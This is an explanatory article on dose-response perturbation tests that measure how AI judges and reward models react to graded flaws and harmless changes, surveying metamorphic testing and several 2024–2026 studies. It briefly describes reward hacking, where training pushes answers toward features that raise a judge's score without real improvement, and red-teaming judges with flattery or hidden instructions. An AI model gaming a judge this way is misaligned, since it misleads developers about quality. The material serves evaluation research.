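# Dose-response perturbation tests for finding where AI judges fail

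## What a model judge is and what a graded test measures

A dose-response perturbation test is a way to find out what affects an AI judge's grades. The tester changes one feature of a text by increasing amounts, has the judge grade every version, and plots the score against the amount of change. The name comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where a dose-response curve shows how strongly an organism reacts to increasing exposure to a substance. Here the substance is a flaw, such as a false statement, or something harmless, such as a blank line, and the reaction is the judge's grade.

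### What a judge does

A model judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or classifies texts or transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. Most judges are large language models, which produce text from a written prompt, and some researchers call them "autograders". Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) write in *Judge Reliability Harness* that model judges have spread because human grading is slow and expensive. Their paper, from the RAND Corporation, describes software for testing such judges.

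In pointwise scoring, the simplest arrangement, the judge receives one text and a criterion and returns a verdict on that text. For example, the prompt might contain a news article, a summary of it, and an instruction to rate the summary's accuracy from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes further variations. A judge can rank a whole list, work with or without a reference answer, and return an explanation or suggestions for improvement along with the verdict.

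Developers use these verdicts to compare systems, label data and train models. In training, a faulty judge does a different kind of damage. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that receive higher rewards. For arithmetic or code, a program can often check the answer and compute the reward. Nobody can write such a program for the quality of a condolence letter, so a judge supplies the reward. A judge is called a reward model when its numerical scores are used to train a model or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

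A reward model's score can reflect very small differences between answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers from 0 to 9. For the training reward, they averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, instead of using the single most likely grade. An answer that makes a 7 slightly more likely and a 6 slightly less likely therefore earns more reward, even if 6 is still the most likely grade. Commercial developers also use reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites the technical report of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, whose developers describe such a reward model and training data built around rubrics (written lists of grading criteria).

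A judge's verdict depends on more than the model. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge configuration as the exact model version, the template that formats its prompt, the rubric, the settings that control how it picks words, the parser and the serving software. The parser, a small program that extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, can introduce errors on its own. If the reply reads "on a scale of 1 to 10, this is a 7" and the parser takes the first number it finds, it records a score of 1.

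Under their definition, changing any of these parts makes a new judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a typo or a line break in the prompt as noise and counts only a restructured prompt, such as one with the rubric items in a new order, as a new judge. The stricter definition is easier to apply because the tester doesn't have to decide how large a prompt change must be before old results stop being valid.

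### What agreement with human labels leaves open

The usual way to check a judge is to collect texts that people have already graded, run the judge on them, and report how closely the two sets of grades match. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, describe this as the typical last step in setting up a judge, and object that it covers only one aspect of validity. (Validity is the question of whether a score measures the thing it claims to measure. Reliability is the separate question of whether the score comes out the same when one measures again.)

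The problem with a fixed set of texts is that their features are correlated. Suppose the accurate summaries in the set are also the long ones. A judge that checks facts will match the human grades, but so will a judge that only rewards length. Counting matches can't distinguish the two judges, because the set contains no summary that is long and wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that when the process that generated an item fixes both its label and its surface form, a judge can reproduce the labels without assessing quality.

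An average also hides which mistakes a judge makes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two judges with similar overall accuracy may fail for different reasons. One might overlook factual errors, while the other catches them but changes its choice when the two answers swap places. A hospital that wants to screen summaries of patient records could use the second judge by running every comparison in both orders, but it could not use the first.

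The human labels used to check a judge can also be poor, so close agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean the judge is good. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who supply these labels often work from vague instructions, and that researchers define criteria such as "fluency" differently from one study to the next.

Finally, the texts a judge grades change. Dev and colleagues object that agreement on a small validation set gives little assurance about what happens when the formatting, wording or length of the input varies, as it will in use. During training the texts change in a particular direction, because training moves the model's answers towards whatever raises the score. If extra headings raise it, the answers tend to acquire extra headings, and eventually the judge is grading a kind of text that was not in the validation set. The scores then rise without the answers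 getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

None of this shows how the verdict changes when one thing about the text changes, and finding out requires making that change.

### A summary with false statements added

Suppose a tester has an article about a city council's decision to repair a bridge, and an accurate twelve-sentence summary of it. The tester makes four copies of the summary and inserts one, two, four and eight false statements into them, respectively. For example, one might be that the council voted unanimously, when the article reports two votes against. Each insertion is a perturbation, a deliberate, controlled change to what the judge reads. The dose is the size of the perturbation, here the number of false statements. Two judges then score all five versions for accuracy from 1 to 10. As a check, they also score copies of the original summary with extra blank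 lines instead of false statements. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Number inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, judge A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| False statements, judge B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Blank lines, judge A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Blank lines, judge B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Plotting the scores in each row against the dose gives a response curve. A curve based on a single summary is only rough, so a real test repeats the procedure over many texts and plots the average score.

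A tester who compared only the clean summary with the worst one would find no difference between the two judges, since both drop from 9 to 2. A validation set of only very good and very bad summaries would have the same problem. The judges differ on the summaries in between. Judge B gives a summary with two false statements the same 9 as the clean one, and it may mostly have to grade summaries like that in practice, because a competent model seldom makes eight errors in one page. Judge B also takes marks off for blank lines, and more for four blank lines than for two false statements.

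Factual accuracy is a target feature in this test, a property the judge should respond to. The score should fall as errors accumulate, preferably starting with the first one. Blank lines are a nuisance feature, a property the judge should ignore, so the score should stay the same however many are added. Whether a feature is a target or a nuisance depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal should not change a score for accuracy alone, but it may well change a score for tone. Chen, Chen and colleagues note that changing two words can alter the correct verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged, so a count of changed words is a poor measure of dose for a target feature.

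A tester needs both kinds of curve to interpret either one. A judge that gives everything a 7 has a flat curve for blank lines, typos and any other insertion. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Another judge might lower its score whenever the text looks disturbed. Its curve for false statements falls as it should, but this means little because its curve for blank lines falls too. The example has a similar weakness, since the eight inserted sentences make the summary longer as well as less true. A more careful version would replace true sentences with false ones of the same length, or add a series of copies with true sentences inserted.

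For a pairwise judge, the tester pairs each altered copy with the clean one and plots on the vertical axis how often the judge prefers the clean text. At dose zero the two texts are identical, so the judge should declare a tie or, if the prompt forces a choice, pick each side about half the time. The curve should then rise with the number of errors. For a judge that only answers "accurate" or "inaccurate", the tester can plot the share of copies it marks as inaccurate.

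### Where the method comes from

The practice of stating in advance how an output should change comes from software engineering. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether a given output is right, but many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that a route is really the shortest may be impractical. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from the end back to the start must be the same. The shortest distances from the start to any point on the route and from that point to the end must also add up to the total. If the program breaks either rule, a tester can tell that it has an error without knowing the right answer.

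A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. Such relations are easy to apply to AI judges, because people who disagree about whether a summary deserves a 7 or an 8 can still agree that adding a false statement should not raise its score. Terragni (2026) stresses in *From Untestable to Testable* that a relation, once written, can be used in any number of automatically generated tests without labelling each one. A person must still check that the inserted statement is false.

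The graded scale comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. The field goes back to the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber and to Gustav Fechner, who named it in an 1860 book. An experimenter presents sounds or weights of graded strength and records which ones a person can detect. By convention, the threshold is the weakest stimulus the person detects half the time. A judge's threshold is the number of errors at which it reaches a stated detection rate. Weber also found that the smallest noticeable increase grows in proportion to what is already there, so a person who notices a coin added to an empty hand may not notice one added to a hand full of coins. Judges may not follow this pattern, but the possibility that they do is one reason to double the dose at each step, as the bridge example does, instead of adding one error at a time.

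Item analysis comes from psychometrics, the theory of measuring abilities and attitudes through tests. It measures how hard each question in a test is and how well the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) matches the text being judged to the examinee, the rubric to the test, and the judge to the scorer. Borrowing item analysis is therefore a little awkward, because an examining board mostly wants to know about the candidates, whereas someone testing a judge wants to know about the scorer.

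The reason for changing one thing at a time comes from causal inference. The false statement caused the lower score if the score would have been higher without it, everything else being equal. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a text, one can come much closer by making both versions and submitting each to the judge. Two texts meant to differ in only one feature are a counterfactual pair. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one way to make such a pair. A model writes two replies to the same conversation, one that satisfies a rubric and one that violates it, and the judge then grades each reply separately. It is difficult to ensure that the two replies differ in nothing else.

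Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, combine the causal idea with the graded scale. They treat each corruption of the input as an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, raise its severity step by step, and test whether the judge's performance declines as it should.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought behavioural tests of this kind to language models with a method called CheckList. It predates the present use of models as judges and applied the method to systems for tasks such as classifying tweets as positive or negative. Two of CheckList's three types of test come directly from metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city's name with another, and requires the prediction to stay the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter in a known way. For example,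 adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the prediction more positive. These tests correspond to the flat curve and the falling curve, but they use a single step instead of a scale, so they can show that a system fails without showing how large a flaw it takes.

Red-teaming is an open-ended search, by people or other models, for inputs that make a system fail. Someone red-teaming a judge might try flattery, hidden instructions or strange formatting in any order, and keep the inputs that produce a wrong verdict.

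## Stating how the judge's score should change

A metamorphic relation lets a tester detect a scoring error without knowing the correct score for the bridge summary, which nobody can look up. If the accuracy score rises after a false statement is added, the judge has scored at least one of the two versions wrongly.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a rule of this kind as an implication:

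R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the system under test, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. R_in describes how the inputs differ, for example "x′ is x with one false statement added". R_out describes what must hold between the two outputs. The test fails only if the inputs satisfy R_in and the outputs don't satisfy R_out. The model's instructions stay the same throughout, so a judge's prompt and rubric must not change between the two runs. Otherwise the tester would be comparing two judge configurations.

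Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example from question answering. They gave GPT-4o a sentence about glaciers and a question, and told it to answer "unknown" if the sentence did not contain the answer. It answered "unknown" at first, but "cirque" when they added random extra spaces to the text. The spaces should not have changed the answer, whichever answer is right.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a relation as a necessary condition, which a correct system must satisfy but a faulty one may satisfy too. Cho and colleagues also had labelled answers, so they could measure how often this happens. In about 27% of their tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the answer to the original input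 was wrong. Similarly, a judge that overrates every summary by three points will pass any test that only compares its scores with each other.

### Invariance and direction as inequalities

Let S(x) be the judge's score for the original text and S(x′) its score for the altered one. For a nuisance feature, such as blank lines, the score should stay within a tolerance ε:

|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ ε

This is an invariance relation. For an added flaw, the score must not rise by more than the tolerance:

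S(x′) ≤ S(x) + ε

This is a directional relation. If a high score means something bad, as it does for a toxicity judge, the inequality reverses, and the score after adding an insult must satisfy S(x′) ≥ S(x) − ε.

The tolerance ε is needed because many judges give the same text different scores on different runs. Zheng and colleagues warn that an apparent violation may be ordinary random variation. The LLMORPH software treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1, which would be too strict for a judge whose scores on a 10-point scale move by a whole point between identical runs. With a tolerance of 3, a tester would miss most of the effects they are looking for. A tester can reasonably base ε on how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same unaltered text repeatedly.

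The directional relation is easier to satisfy than it may seem. Judge B in the bridge example gave 9, 9, 9, 6 and 2 as the false statements accumulated. Its score never rose, so it passes at every dose, although it failed to notice the first two errors. To catch this, the tester has to require a drop of at least some amount δ:

S(x′) ≤ S(x) − δ

With δ = 1, judge B fails at one and two false statements and passes at four and eight, while judge A passes throughout. The stricter relation requires the stronger assumption that a single false statement deserves a lower grade on the scale being used. That seems fair on a 10-point accuracy scale, but on a 3-point scale a summary with one small error might reasonably keep the top grade.

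*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) required the judge's score to drop when an answer was damaged. Its benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers. Most have one of 22 kinds of damage, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas, and 516 have changes that deserve no penalty. A model wrote the damaged answers, and people with training in the field checked every one, accepting it only if it ought to lose marks. The judges of the time missed more than half of the damage on average.

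The FBI results also show why a tester needs both kinds of relation. When the prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo for an explanation and a score, it left the score unchanged for 54% of the factually damaged answers and 71% of the harmlessly changed ones. With a rubric added to the prompt, those figures rose to 73% and 96%. The rubric had made the score less likely to change for any reason, but someone who ran only the invariance test would have concluded that it improved the judge. The coarse scale may partly explain this, since the rubric prompt allowed only grades from 1 to 3, and a range of 1 to 5 helped slightly.

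A judge can also make the opposite mistake of marking down harmless changes. In another setup, Doddapaneni and colleagues showed the judges a reference answer and counted how often a damaged answer still received full marks. Llama-3-70B looked best by far, giving full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category. But it was also strict with the harmlessly changed answers, giving full marks to only 13% of them.

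### The criterion decides the direction

Suppose the tester adds a true and relevant detail to the bridge summary, such as the cost of the repair. What should happen to the score? Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that this has no general answer. Added detail should lower a score for concision, but it should raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing and important. Likewise, formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness (whether a text sticks to its source) and relevant to a judge of professionalism. For the four cases, the relations are:

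| Change to the text | Criterion | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant detail added | Concision | S(x′) ≤ S(x) + ε |
| Missing, important detail added | Coverage | S(x′) ≥ S(x) − ε |
| Formatting made untidy | Faithfulness | \|S(x′) − S(x)\| ≤ ε |
| Formatting made untidy | Professionalism | S(x′) ≤ S(x) + ε |

The expected change also depends on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label, which is clearly right when there are only three labels. But Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may properly raise a numerical sentiment score. So a tester can't take a relation written for a classifier and apply it unchanged to a judge that grades from 1 to 10.

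The expected score change is hardest to state for a criterion such as "overall quality", because one can argue that almost any edit should raise the score or lower it. For example, a paraphrase in plainer words could be seen as improving an answer or making it worse. One solution is to apply the same edit to two answers and check only whether the judge still prefers the same one.

### Asking only that the ranking stay the same

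Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, chose this approach for reward models. Ideally, they write, a reward model would give similar scores to two inputs with the same meaning. But putting quotation marks around an answer preserves its meaning and arguably makes its style worse, which would justify a lower score. If both answers get the quotation marks, the ranking should survive:

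RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l) exactly when RM(x̃, ỹ_w) > RM(x̃, ỹ_l)

RM is the reward model's score, x is the user's request, and y_w and y_l are the better and worse answers. The tilde marks the altered versions.

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. Some use fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors or a translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets mathematics, code or safety. They measured how much less often each of ten leading reward models preferred the better answer after the change.

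The largest drops left some models below the 50% expected from guessing. The drop in mathematics has the clearest explanation. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the better answer put its result in a LaTeX box and the worse answer put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the box. Model rankings also changed. The classifier-type reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

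Checking only the ranking can miss large changes in the scores. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward influences training. Some of the 28 transformations also change the two answers in different ways. One writes "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. Since misleading comments are a real defect in code, a reward model that changes its preference here is harder to fault than one that does so when "# bad" is added to both programs.

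Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat, the model's accuracy dropped by an average of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a model trained in the standard way. The improvement extended to transformations other than paraphrase, but the model was about three points less accurate on the unaltered chat pairs.

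### A fixed set of tests

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness software applies one set of tests to many judges. Dev and colleagues divide the tests into consistency tests, where the score should stay the same, and discriminative tests, where it should change. The consistency tests include layout changes (blank lines, extra spaces within lines, and indentation), a paraphrase, longer and shorter versions with the same content, and repetition of the same text. The main discriminative test is the label flip, which rewrites a response so that it clearly deserves the opposite verdict. Another test generates texts aimed at each grade on a scale.

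Dev and colleagues tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Three of the four benchmarks call for a verdict on a single text. PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. In HarmBench, the judge decides whether a response is harmful, and FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety. The researchers took only ten items from each to save money and reviewing time. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges.

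| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text repeated | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout changes (range of three tests) | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than rewording does. FORTRESS is an exception, with its lowest result on the label flip. The other two benchmarks have their lowest results on layout, but the conclusion is doubtful for PERSUADE. Repeating an essay unchanged produced the expected grade 37.5% of the time, compared with 35% for the worst layout test. With ten essays and four judges, that is a difference of one verdict in forty.

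An invariance relation compares S(x′) with S(x), the judge's own score for the original, but Dev and colleagues' harness counted a verdict as correct if it matched an expected score from outside. If the expected grade for an essay is 5 and a judge always gives it a 4, whatever the layout, the judge is perfectly stable but fails every layout test. The figures therefore mix ordinary disagreement about grades with sensitivity to layout. This may also explain why paraphrased essays did better than exact copies, which would be very odd if the figures measured stability alone. On HarmBench the gap between repetition and layout is wider, at 6 to 18 points, so a real effect of layout is more plausible there. Wu and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by subtracting accuracy before the change from accuracy after it.

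The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains transcripts of agents that received harmful requests. One model planned a series of edits to the agent's messages, and another carried them out. In sixteen transcripts the edits introduced a violation of the rubric, and in sixteen they made the transcript meet it. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this benchmark because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.

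| Judge | Inserted violations, % correct | Corrected transcripts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.75 | 93.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 93.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5 | 93.75 |

Opus 4.5 missed five of the sixteen violations and wrongly faulted one corrected transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly faulted four corrected transcripts. This difference matters when choosing a judge to screen agents for misconduct, but overall accuracy doesn't show it, because both judges got 81% of the transcripts right. With so few transcripts, though, chance could account for much of the difference.

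Human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations before the test could use them. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of the model that wrote the edits. Without the review, a judge that found no violation in one of these transcripts might well have been right.

### Deriving the tests from the judge's own criterion

The harness uses the same tests for every judge, so some tests will not suit a particular judge's criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE, published in October 2026, to write new tests for each judge. It starts from six fixed requirements: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. Monotonicity is another name for the directional relation, and robustness to irrelevant changes is another name for invariance. Subadditivity, in its usual mathematical sense, means that the effect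 of two changes together should be no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample inputs, and lists the abilities that the criterion calls for. For each ability, it writes recipes that pair a change to a text with the relation that should hold between the scores before and after. It then applies each recipe to texts. For a toxicity judge, for example, the agent listed recognising insults that contain no swear words. It took a neutral sentence about an energy programme in a city district and added a remark comparing the local association to a daycare room that needs large print and pictures. The expected relation was S_aug ≥ S_base − ε, where S_aug is the score with the insult and S_base the score without it. A judge that missed the insult would give both texts the same score and pass, so this test only catches a judge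 that scores the insulting version lower by more than ε.

An automatically written test can go wrong in three places, and Ludwick and Hsiao check each one:

- A: the recipe and its relation suit the judge's criterion.
- Z: the altered text really contains the change that the recipe asks for.
- I: the expected relation applies to this particular pair of texts.

A test case is valid, which they write as J, only if all three hold. By the chain rule of probability,

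Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z)

The vertical bar means "given that". For SANE, the figures were 0.812, 0.708 and 0.987, which multiply to about 0.57 (0.568 before rounding). The agent wrote 133 recipes, which at ten cases each could have produced 1,330 tests. The check on the criterion left 108 recipes, or 1,080 cases. The text contained the intended change in about 765 of these, and the relation also applied in about 755.

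Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from recipes that don't suit the judge and texts that don't carry out the recipe, because the relation almost always applies once a case passes both checks. The RAND harness's rates for the three steps were 0.714, 0.860 and 0.986, or 0.606 overall. Its standard recipes suited the judges less often, but the model writing the texts carried them out more reliably, perhaps because adding blank lines is easier than writing a subtle insult.

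Ludwick and Hsiao compared the two programs on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, using Claude Opus 5 to generate the tests for both. They call a recipe and its cases a test family, and they accepted a family if at least six of its ten cases were valid. SANE produced 77 validated families from 133 candidates, and the RAND harness produced 21 from 35. The success rates are nearly the same, at 58% and 60%, so SANE's advantage comes from having many more recipes to try. SANE's tests found faults in all five judges, while the RAND harness's tests found faults only in the judges of faithfulness, fluency and coherence.

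The size of the advantage depends on the threshold. If all ten cases must be valid, SANE keeps 22 families, 8 of which find a fault, and the RAND harness keeps 14, 7 of which do. These counts may also overstate the number of real faults. Each judge scored each text only once, and a family counted if it had a single violation, which a chance fluctuation larger than ε could produce.

A comparison with human labels gives stronger evidence. FaithBench is a set of summaries that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how well their scores separated the two groups, and then by how many faithfulness tests they passed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the RAND harness. Judges of different quality had similarly high pass rates on the RAND harness. It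 had only 55 valid cases here, compared with 165 for SANE, which may explain part of the difference in correlation. No similar comparison exists for the other four criteria.

Ludwick and Hsiao got their validity figures by running GPT-5.2 three times on each of the three checks and taking the majority answer. Runs of the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so all three could apply the same wrong meaning of "professional", and the error would then look like a fault in the judge. They acknowledge that human reviewers would give an independent estimate of the errors in these checks. In the FBI benchmark, people checked every damaged answer, which is slower but doesn't rely on one model to decide whether another has been tested fairly.

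### How a sound judge fails a faulty test

Suppose a tester runs a length test on a judge of concision, but the test was meant for accuracy judges and requires longer and shorter versions of an answer to score the same. The longer version scores 5 and the shorter one 8, so the tester reports a bias against long answers. The judge followed its instructions, and the error is in the requirement that the scores match. Retraining the judge or rewriting its prompt to remove the supposed bias will make it worse at judging concision.

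Such errors could be common enough to dominate a result. If somebody had run all 1,330 potential SANE cases without checking them, about 575 would have been invalid. If a flawless judge broke the stated relation in half of those (an invented but not extreme figure), it would have failed 22% of the tests.

The best evidence on real false alarms comes from a large study by Cho and colleagues using LLMORPH. The study tests language models on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. It doesn't cover judges, but it uses the same kind of relations. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 1,024 papers and ran 36 of them on three models in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models broke the relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

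They then examined more than 900 of the violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. This suggests a real failure rate of about 11% rather than 18%, but the estimate is rough because the sample took equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation. Elsewhere, Cho and colleagues report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so an average for a whole test suite is little help in interpreting one relation.

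The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One relation, for instance, requires the answer to stay the same when spelling mistakes are added. The program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which is arguably too garbled for a changed answer to count as a failure. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are correct, but the software counted them as different. A judge that returns a number largely avoids this comparison problem, but faulty changes to the input affect it just as much.

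To explain why metamorphic testing works, Terragni uses the fact that a number and its negative have the same square. A program can negate a number exactly, so if the two squares differ, the program under test is at fault. "Paraphrase this answer" has no exact implementation, so a paraphrase can change the facts. For example, if it drops "nearly" from "nearly all residents", an accuracy judge should lower the score.

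Zheng and colleagues describe a tension between choosing too strong a relation, which raises false alarms, and too weak a relation, which misses real failures. They add that relations written by language models often sound plausible but are invalid, so automation may replace the work of writing relations with the work of checking them.

Repeating the test does not expose a faulty relation. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because a garbled question stays garbled in every run. A tester who kept only the most repeatable failures would therefore end up with a larger share of false alarms of this kind. To find them, someone has to read the altered texts and use the judge's criterion to decide whether the score should have changed.

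## Building a scale of small to large changes

A metamorphic relation gives the direction a score should move. To plot a response curve, the tester also has to decide which changes count as small and which as large. The bridge example measured the size of a change by the number of false statements, one of several possible units.

### Choosing the unit of dose

The share of words or characters altered is the easiest unit to automate. A program can garble 5% of the characters in any text, and using a percentage makes short and long texts comparable. This unit suits typing errors and other surface noise, but it works badly for changes in accuracy, since adding a single "not" can reverse an answer's main point.

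For factual accuracy, the number of errors is a better unit because a person can count them and each one is a reason to lower the score. But one error matters more in a two-sentence answer than in a full page, so if the texts differ in length, the tester may prefer the share of claims that are false.

In plans and agent transcripts, the tester can remove a share of the steps. If the prompt sets explicit requirements, the tester can count how many the answer meets. For example, an invitation might have to give a date, a place, a price and a contact. This count matches a rubric directly, but the requirements may differ in importance (an invitation is useless without a date but only inconvenient without a contact). Few claims have a known limit, but for those that do, the distance from the limit can serve as the dose. If a shelf can hold 50 kg, advising a load of 55 kg is a small error and advising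 500 kg is a large one.

A tester could also grade errors by the harm they might do. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct transcripts of AI agents working in a simulated hospital records system and put one error into each copy. Fixed rules assigned every error to one of four tiers, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death. A tenfold overdose went into the top tier and a tenfold underdose into the one below. No clinician had reviewed the tiers. Hospitals would want a judge to be most reliable on the worst errors, and the six judges did detect top-tier errors more reliably than the rest. But nine of the twelve top-tier errors were overdoses, and the judges were good at spotting wrong doses in general, so the result can't show that they respond to harm itself.

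### What makes a scale usable

The scale should start at dose zero, with a text that is processed like the others but not damaged. If a model rewrites each text while inserting errors, it should also rewrite the dose-zero text without inserting any. Otherwise, a drop in the judge's score between dose zero and dose one could come from the rewriting.

The doses should also be close together around the threshold. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that uses language models to grade students' short answers about handling difficult situations, such as a clash between two project leaders. Spelling was not part of the criterion. They garbled random characters at ten rates from 5% to 50% and rescored 545 answers at each rate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 3.11 for the originals and 2.98 at a rate of 30%, then fell to 2.80 at 35%,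 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. If they had tested only 10%, 30% and 50%, they would have known just that most of the drop came between 30% and 50%. A tester who doesn't know where the threshold is can first run a few widely spaced doses on a small sample, then add more doses where the score starts to change.

The range should also be realistic. In Walsh and Ivan's illustration, a 30% rate turned "scoring" into "ecsrind" and "robust" into "rnobstOo". Hardly any student would hand in an answer like that, so the sharp drop at 40% matters little in practice. A tester interested in ordinary typing errors would do better to choose doses between 0 and 10%.

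Finally, the tester should have evidence that each version is worse than the last. The simplest way to get it is to nest the doses, so that each version keeps all the errors of the previous one and adds more. If the tester draws a new set of errors for each version instead, a text with two trivial errors may be better than one with a single serious error.

An automatic check of the results that doesn't use a language model can also confirm the order. *GAUGE* (2026) describes 12 configurations of one AI agent, some of them crippled by settings such as a step limit too low for the agent to finish its task. Such a check gave the crippled configurations an average reward of 0.05 and the good and medium ones 0.65. This confirms the large gap between the two groups but not the order within them.

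Very fine steps can also fail because people can't tell them apart. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades factual errors on a nine-level severity scale, but human raters in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six of the levels. If a judge gives the same score to two neighbouring levels that people can't distinguish, that is hardly evidence of a flaw in the judge.

### The setting and the actual change

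The nominal dose is the setting the tester chose, and the realised dose is the change measured in the text. The two can differ because of rounding, because the program or model making the edits doesn't follow the setting exactly, or because the same number of edits changes a larger share of a shorter text.

WorkflowPerturb is a large set of damaged workflows, which are plans listing steps and the order in which they depend on each other. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, started from 4,973 workflows and made three kinds of change: deleting steps, merging steps, and rewording them. They applied each kind at severities of 10, 30 and 50%, which gave 44,757 variants. For a workflow with n steps and a severity s, the number of steps to alter was

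N = max(1, ⌈n × s⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The median workflow has only six steps, so rounding has a large effect:

| Steps in the workflow | Altered at 10% | Altered at 30% | Altered at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) |
| 6 | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) |
| 41 (the longest) | 5 (12%) | 13 (32%) | 21 (51%) |

Kanda and colleagues had GPT-4o make the edits and used a program to count them. On the first attempt, 18% of the deletions, 28% of the merges and 45% of the rewordings failed this check. Repeated attempts and stronger models fixed nearly all of them, and a final recount flagged 175 variants. The researchers also read 90 variants and rejected one. It was supposed to merge two steps, printing a shipping label and sending the parcel, but it left out the second, and counting steps can't distinguish that deletion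 from a merge.

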